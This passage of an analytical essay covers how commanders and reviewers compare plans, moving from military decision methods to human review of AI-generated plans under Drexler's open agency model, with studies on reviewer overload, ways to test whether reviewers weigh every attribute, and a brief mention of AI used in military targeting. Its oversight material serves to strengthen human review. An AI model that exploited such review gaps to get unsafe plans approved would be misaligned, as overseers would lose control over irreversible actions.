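These scores, like those in many software tools, depend on which other plans are in the table, and so do the ranks. South is a throwaway because it is worse than Center on every attribute. Without South, North and Center tie, at 6 each by ranks and at 200 each by scores. Adding South makes Center win by one method and North by the other. The staff could avoid this by fixing the ends of each scale before seeing the plans. The Army's advice to remind the commander of the raw figures also helps, since they show what advantages come with the extra 32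 casualties.

There is less guidance on which attributes to include. In *Tactical Decision Making*, a thesis on infantry battalions, Davis reviewed the literature and found no agreement on how to select or use them. Brender would use the two to four most serious risks and leave out anything the staff can't measure, such as public sentiment or the enemy's resolve. That makes the scores easier to check, but it can exclude hard-to-measure risks before the comparison starts.

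### Recognizing a plan instead

In the 1980s, Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco studied how fire commanders make decisions and proposed a different account, the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced commander recognizes the situation as a familiar kind, which brings a plausible plan to mind. The commander imagines carrying it out and goes ahead if it seems to work. If it has a flaw, the commander repairs it or thinks of another plan.

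This is close to Simon's satisficing, and Klein claims that experience tends to bring a good option to mind first. Klein and colleagues found in 1995 that skilled chess players usually think of a good move first. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab found that when skilled people dropped their first idea for a later one, the later one was significantly worse. But a chess player can see the whole board and has learned from thousands of finished games, while a commander may face a hidden enemy and a kind of battle that nobody on the staff has fought.

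Field studies also suggest that officers often don't follow the formal process. Thunholm (2000), in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* ("A step toward a prescriptive model for military tactical decision making"), cites several studies of exercises in which experienced officers made most of their decisions in other ways. These studies don't show that the officers' decisions were better than those the formal process would have produced.

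Thunholm also argued that the formal process is a poor use of time. The Swedish army's version had 21 steps, and officers learned to write at least three detailed plans, each covering the whole battle. In a real battle each side keeps reacting to the other, so Thunholm doubted that any of these plans would match what happened. He thought staffs should spend more of their time understanding the situation. His alternative builds on a method by Klein and John Schmitt in which the commander picks a plan early and the staff tests it and works out the details. The premise is that an acceptable plan now is better than one that looks superior on paper but arrives too late.

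Thunholm later tested such a method with division-level planning groups in the Swedish army. They planned about 20 percent faster than groups that used the formal process, and their plans were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation. The army adopted the method, and Swedish officers use it mainly at lower tactical levels, according to Wallin's *Rethinking Military Planning*.

In 2003, an Army laboratory at Fort Leavenworth tried Klein and Schmitt's version for two weeks with a brigade staff of serving and retired officers. The participants liked it and estimated, without a timed comparison, that it took at least 30 percent less time than the formal process. The method's designers were among those who reported the trial.

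There is fairly good evidence that recognition-based planning saves time, but only weak evidence that it produces better plans. Part of the problem is that researchers don't agree on what makes a tactical decision good, as Thunholm acknowledged in 2000. He proposed six standards, which he called subjective, including speed and originality. A quick method that encourages bold plans has a built-in advantage under standards like these.

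Commanders also have more than two methods to choose from. *Understanding Problem Solving Strategies* (Pounds and Fallesen, 1994), written for the Army Research Institute, catalogued 66 strategies in three classes: managing information, controlling progress and making choices. Compensatory and noncompensatory rules are only part of the third class. Pounds and Fallesen thought that people at work combine fragments of these strategies. A commander might recognize one promising plan, drop another because it needs too much fuel, and compare the first with a third on casualties alone. They meant the catalogue as a starting point for research, because little was known about how often people use each strategy or how well it works.

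### What comparison protects against

Defenders of the formal process reply that comparing plans guards against fixating on the first idea. A commander who misreads the situation and tests a plan by imagining how it would play out will rely on the same misreading, so the test may not reveal the mistake. Someone who has to develop a serious second plan may notice facts that don't fit the first reading.

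Comparing courses of action also lets others inspect the reasons for a choice. A subordinate can ask where the estimate of 42 casualties came from, or object to the weight given to fuel. When an officer chooses by recognition, there is less to check. Thunholm argued that a preference can be legitimate even when an officer can't explain where it came from, which may be true but doesn't help anyone reviewing the decision.

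These benefits depend on the alternatives being plans the staff could actually use. Adding two throwaway plans doesn't keep the staff from fixating on one option, and it makes the choice look more careful than it was. Brender points out that sound plans that are rejected can still become backups or the basis for deceiving the enemy.

Klein and Schmitt's method has its own safeguards. In a "PreMortem", the staff imagines that the plan has failed and looks for the reasons. The staff at Fort Leavenworth insisted on doing this in every round of planning and moved it earlier each time. In a separate interview, the staff can question the commander about the reasons for the plan. When a new order forced drastic changes, the participants didn't seem to cling to their old plan, though this was a single episode. They did worry about rushing through the mission analysis to get to a plan. A rushed analysis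 could lead a commander to misread the situation.

A commander who has handled many similar situations may need only one plan and a determined effort to find its flaws. Comparison seems more valuable when the situation is unfamiliar or when someone else has to check the reasoning. Advocates of recognition fairly object that inexperienced planners will also compare plans badly, but a written comparison at least gives a more experienced person something to correct.

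### When software writes the plans

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system to automate military planning from mission analysis to the choice of a plan. A language model would interpret orders from higher headquarters, other AI tools would assess terrain and the enemy, and simulations suited to each level of command would war-game the plans.

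This is a design for a system. Park and colleagues note that secrecy makes existing systems hard to assess and that few public evaluations cover the whole process. They also report that researchers have had language models play opposing national leaders in simulated crises, and that the U.S. military has used Anthropic's Claude to help analyze intelligence and prioritize targets. The simulations tested how models reason, and the military's use of Claude shows that commanders find it worth using. Neither shows whether commanders choose better among plans written by a model than among plans written by a staff.

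The most predictable change with AI is that staffs could produce plans with little effort. A staff that can barely war-game one plan could have twenty by the afternoon, and would spend more of its time war-gaming and comparing them. Checking that the plans are distinguishable would also matter more, since a model can easily write the same plan in many versions. If simulations do the war-gaming too, the reviewer has to trust estimates that nobody on the staff produced.

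Officers may also understand a plan less well if they didn't help write it. Thunholm cites Schmitt and Klein, who observed that planning teaches people about the problem, and that much of the thinking behind a plan can get lost when one group writes it and another carries it out. If software writes the plan, none of the people who carry it out will have written it.

The officers at Fort Leavenworth never asked for a tool to generate or evaluate plans, and mostly wanted better ways to see the battlefield. They were using a method built around a single plan, and the tools of 2003 were far more limited, so officers today might answer differently. Still, their answers suggest another use for AI, in which the commander sketches a plan first and the model looks for ways it could fail. The plan would then be based on the officers' own understanding, and they would have one plan to examine instead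 of twenty, but a commander who had misread the situation would depend on the model to detect the mistake.

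## How many AI-generated options can a reviewer weigh fully?

The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed a way to use advanced AI safely, called the open agency model. Several AI systems propose different plans, others compare and criticize them, and a person chooses. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, within a budget and a schedule, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler argues against giving a large task to a single AI agent that makes its own plans and carries them out.

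Drexler thinks having people review AI-generated plans can work even if the AI systems only usually do roughly what people intend. A bad plan is one proposal among many, and people discard most proposals anyway. Plans also have to be in a form that other systems can carry out, so people can read them first.

If the critics score plans A to D correctly on all five attributes but the manager reads only the effectiveness scores, the manager will pick A despite its low score for reversibility. That choice also weakens the later safeguards, because monitoring a plan helps less if nobody can undo its effects.

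Generating more plans makes this worse. Suppose scores on effectiveness and reversibility follow bell curves and have a correlation of −.5, so effective plans tend to be hard to undo. On average, the most effective of three plans is then .42 standard deviations less reversible than a typical plan, and the most effective of sixteen is .88 less reversible. This happens even if the manager reads the same column just as carefully each time, because the top plan in a longer list tends to be more extreme.

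### Choosing among drones designed by AI

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, ran the most direct experiment so far. They asked 156 students, 29 of them drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 taking an engineering course, to pick the best drone from sets of 2, 8 and 16 that a generative AI system had designed. Each set had its own design problem. Students chose from each set three times, once from 3D pictures, once from seven performance figures such as hover time, cost and maximum lift, and once from both together.

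| Share who chose the best drone | 2 options | 8 options | 16 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures only | 10.6% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Figures only | 96.9% | 47.5% | 41.3% |
| Pictures and figures | 63.8% | 30.0% | 24.4% |
| Random picks | 50.0% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Figures only, corrected for guessing | .94 | .40 | .37 |
| Pictures and figures, corrected for guessing | .28 | .20 | .19 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the larger sets overwhelmed people, and recommend showing fewer drone designs at a time. The raw percentages fall as the sets grow, but partly because a guess is less likely to be right. After the standard correction for guessing, there is still a big drop between 2 and 8 designs when people saw only figures, but hardly any between 8 and 16. People struggling with 8 designs should have done noticeably worse with 16, unless they had already stopped reading most of the designs at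 8.

Another likely explanation for the drop between 2 and 8 is that the first problem was much easier. The better of the two drones hovered for 429 seconds instead of 212, lifted 50 kilograms instead of 27, and cost $187 less. Its only disadvantage was a little extra weight. In the set of eight, the best drone lifted 45 kilograms and cost $995, while its main rival lifted 11 kilograms, cost $623 and hovered two seconds longer, so people had to decide what the extra lift was worth. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't set out to vary the number of options as a main variable. They did find that seeing the set of 16 before or after the set of 8 made no significant difference to students' accuracy.

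The definition of the best drone also matters. Xu and colleagues gave equal weight to hover time, cost, maximum lift, and maximum lift minus the drone's own weight. The last two are nearly the same, so lift counted about twice. In the set of 16, the winner had the longest hover time and the greatest lift but cost $1,584. If we instead score hover time, lift and cost from 0 for the worst drone to 1 for the best, and count cost double, an $806 drone wins. When people saw pictures and figures, 36 percent chose it. Some of the recorded mistakes may therefore be reasonable choices by people who cared more about cost.

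Still, most people probably didn't weigh everything. Most finished the study within 40 minutes, which leaves little more than four minutes for each of the nine choices. The table for 16 drones held 112 figures, and weighing them all by hand would take about ten minutes at the pace Bettman and colleagues measured.

### What the pictures did

People chose best when they saw only the numbers for each drone. Adding pictures lowered their accuracy for every set of drones. With two drones, 155 people chose the better one from the numbers, but 55 of them switched to the other when they also saw the pictures. The best drone in every set had an unusual shape, and people who saw only pictures did worse than chance because they mostly picked drones that looked conventional.

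This resembles the prominence effect, in that a familiar shape drew people's attention away from the figures. But the scoring used only the figures, so any attention to shape counted as a mistake. The instructions had told people that a design might not work in real life and asked them to use their engineering judgment. One student wrote that the drone with the best statistics probably wouldn't "actually work in real life". That could be a bias or a sensible doubt about the simulator, and we can't tell which from the experiment.

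Xu and colleagues suggest letting people work with the numbers before adding the pictures. Similarly, a reviewer could compare the scores in the table before reading the plans' own descriptions, which may be persuasive for reasons unrelated to the scores.

### Two plans can already be hard to judge

People can misjudge AI-written plans even when comparing only two. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people solve math and trivia questions with step-by-step plans from language models. Before each question, participants saw two plans and said which would help them more. They then followed one of the two, chosen at random, so the researchers could measure which plan led to faster and more accurate answers.

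People preferred the more helpful plan less than 63 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. They favored plans that were short or repeated words from the question, but neither feature predicted how much a plan helped. They also did about equally well with plans they had liked and plans they had disliked. The researchers had checked the quality of all the plans, so many pairs may have been too close for anyone to tell apart. The results are still a warning about plan review, because these people had far less to read than someone reviewing a dozen project plans.

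Some attributes only become visible when someone carries out the plan. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a research idea written by either an expert or a language model. After the work was done, reviewers' scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI-written ideas than for the expert-written ones. An effectiveness column in a table of plans is also a forecast, and it can be inaccurate even if the reviewer weighs it fully.

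### What people do with several AI outputs

There are still good reasons to generate many options. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) points out that a company developing a product needs one excellent idea, and the best idea tends to improve as the number and variety of ideas grow. More options also help in software repair. *A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that pooling patches from several AI systems covered 443 of 500 bugs in a standard test, compared with 396 for the best single system. But a developer applies only one patch per bug, and checking every candidate takes too much work.

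When AI gives people extra options, they seem to either read them and slow down, or leave them largely unread. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which code reviews took longer when reviewers saw more AI-suggested patches, apparently because reviewers felt responsible for checking them. The team then collapsed the patches on the reviewers' screens, and the delay disappeared. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) found no significant rise in reported mental workload when people got many answers from a model instead of one. The paper suggests that participants may not have engaged much with the additional answers.

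People may also favor the middle of a set. In *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, Chen and Jiao (2026) showed 50 people sets of eight posters, handmade to imitate the grids that image generators produce. When the posters varied widely in style, people chose one of the two central designs 56 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. When the posters were similar, the figure was 34 percent. Comparing the two figures is doubtful because the similar sets contained four central posters, but only two of them counted. The preference for the middle of the varied sets is better supported, although the extreme posters may have been less attractive. If people treat plans the same way, asking a model for more varied plans won't necessarily make their choices more varied.

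An AI system can narrow the options before a person chooses. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), 1,600 people fought a simulated forest fire by choosing which burning square to put out next. In one version, people could choose only squares that an AI system rated close to the best. At the most successful setting, they did about 30 percent better than people playing alone and about 2 percent better than the AI system alone.

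This shows that a person can add value to a machine's shortlist, but not that people weighed the remaining squares more fully, because removing bad moves would help even someone who chose at random. The system also rated squares by the players' own goal, whereas a model might screen plans only for effectiveness when the reviewer also cares about reversibility. The shortlist may then contain nothing the reviewer should approve. Lin and colleagues found that models also make more mistakes as lists grow.

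General design advice, such as *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025), tells designers to avoid offering too many options but doesn't specify a limit. The standards also suggest preselecting the most likely option so that people can proceed without reading the rest. That saves time when someone is choosing a suggested reply to a message, but it defeats the purpose of having a person review plans.

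### How the work grows

A table of three options on five attributes has 15 cells. Comparing every pair of options on every attribute also takes 15 comparisons, because three options form three pairs. With eight options on ten attributes, there are 80 cells but 280 comparisons. In general, n options on m attributes give

cells = n × m

pairwise comparisons = m × n(n − 1)/2

By the first count, the number of cells, the larger table is about five times as much work as the smaller one, and by the second it is almost 19 times as much. The number of cells is the fairer measure for the weighted additive rule, because this rule scores each option separately and compares only the totals. By Bettman and colleagues' step counts, full weighing takes 4nm − 1 steps, or 59 for the smaller table and 319 for the larger one, so the effort grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of cells.

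Even someone who prefers comparing options directly doesn't need to make all 280 comparisons. They can compare two options on all ten attributes, keep the better one, and compare it with the next. With eight options, this takes seven rounds, or 70 comparisons.

Neither count includes the work of checking whether the scores are right, which is probably most of the job for a reviewer of AI-written plans. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) gives an idea of the time involved. People took an average of 419 seconds to read two long AI responses to a difficult question and say which was better, or about three and a half minutes per response. Also marking the good and bad passages in detail added only 36 seconds, which suggests that careful reading took most of the time.

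### An estimated range

No study has measured how many AI-generated plans a reviewer can weigh fully. The best we can do is combine these reading times with an assumption about how long it takes to check a score against the plan. If reading a plan takes 3.5 minutes and checking each score takes c minutes, the review takes

n × (3.5 + c × m) minutes

| Plans and attributes | Cells | One minute per score | Half a minute per score |
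|---|---|---|---|
| 2 plans, 5 attributes | 10 | 17 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 3 plans, 4 attributes | 12 | 22.5 minutes | 16.5 minutes |
| 5 plans, 6 attributes | 30 | 47.5 minutes | 32.5 minutes |
| 8 plans, 10 attributes | 80 | 108 minutes | 68 minutes |

One reviewer can probably weigh three to five plans fully on four to six attributes in a session of roughly 25 to 50 minutes. People in the psychological experiments began to simplify at roughly these set sizes. The lower end of the range is safer because people in the voting experiment left much of the table unread even with three candidates.

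Some evidence suggests that people can work with five options when they must score every option on every attribute. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), reviewers scored five AI responses to each prompt on a fixed list of attributes. The six reviewers the researchers kept agreed with an expert panel on 72 to 82 percent of the scores. They needed training first, and the main round of scoring took 163 hours in total. They only had to score the responses and did not have to decide which one to approve.

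The estimate depends on four conditions:

- **Time.** A reviewer with ten minutes can't weigh even two long plans on five attributes. Someone with two hours could get through eight plans on ten attributes, if they kept concentrating.
- **Independence.** The attributes have to add up without affecting each other much. If three of them interact, as speed, reversibility and monitoring did in the earlier example, judging those three together is already about as much as trained people can manage.
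- **Expertise.** The reviewer has to know the field well enough to notice a wrong score. An expert may also need less time per score, as in the last column of the table.
- **Display.** All the plans have to be visible side by side, with the same attributes for each. If the reviewer has to dig the scores out of several pages of prose, each one will take longer.

A tool that calculates the totals barely changes the estimate, because the arithmetic for five plans on six attributes would take less than three minutes by hand, out of a review of about 48 minutes. To review many more plans, the reviewer needs help checking the scores or has to trust them. Several reviewers could share the checking, with one checking reversibility in every plan and another checking cost. Someone would still have to set the weights and make the choice, but no one would have to check all 80 cells alone.

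### Finding out which attributes a reviewer dropped

An organization that relies on human review could test whether its reviewers use every attribute. The simplest method is to record which parts of the table and the plans they open. As in the experiments with information boards, these records can show that a reviewer skipped an attribute, but not that they weighed one they opened.

A short quiz can detect some of this. In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) had 62 people write announcements and similar texts with a language model, then asked them multiple-choice questions about what their finished texts said. People answered 74 percent of the 1,187 questions correctly, or about 66 percent after correcting for lucky guesses among the four answers. They had spent an average of 22 minutes on the text but didn't know the answers to roughly a third of the questions about it.

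Mei and colleagues also trained a model to predict from mouse movements, scrolling and editing which facts a person would recognize. Given one fact the person had recognized and one they hadn't, the model ranked the recognized one higher about 81 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to suggest which sections a reviewer should look at again, but not to prove that someone skipped one. Eye tracking is another possibility. *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) found that people's eyes moved toward the image they would choose about a second before they decided. This helps predict the choice, but it doesn't show which attributes led to it.

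A reviewer can also remember a score but give it no weight. To detect this, someone has to change the score and see whether the choice changes. Under the manager's stated weights, plan D scores 7.60 and plan B scores 7.25. If D's reversibility score drops from 9 to 6, its total drops to 7.15, which should make B the choice. A manager who still picks D may be giving reversibility less weight than they think.

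One such answer could be a slip, so the test needs repeating with different plans. Suppose people go against their own rule one time in five. Someone who ignores reversibility is then four times as likely to keep the same choice as someone who weighs it as they say they do, and 64 times as likely to do so three times in a row.

Researchers have used similar designs to test how people judge AI outputs. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students decided which of eight AI writing suggestions to adopt, four of them deliberately flawed. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), people chose between two travel plans for a traveler with stated priorities. In half the cases, one plan gave up something the traveler wanted for an advantage the traveler didn't care about. Someone who picks that plan is probably responding to that irrelevant advantage.

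An organization could test plan reviewers the same way, by occasionally planting a plan that looks excellent on effectiveness but has an unacceptable score on another attribute. It would have to make sure that nobody could carry out the planted plan, and should probably tell reviewers that such tests happen. Knowing this may make them read more carefully, in which case the results would be a good guide to their reviewing only while the testing continued.
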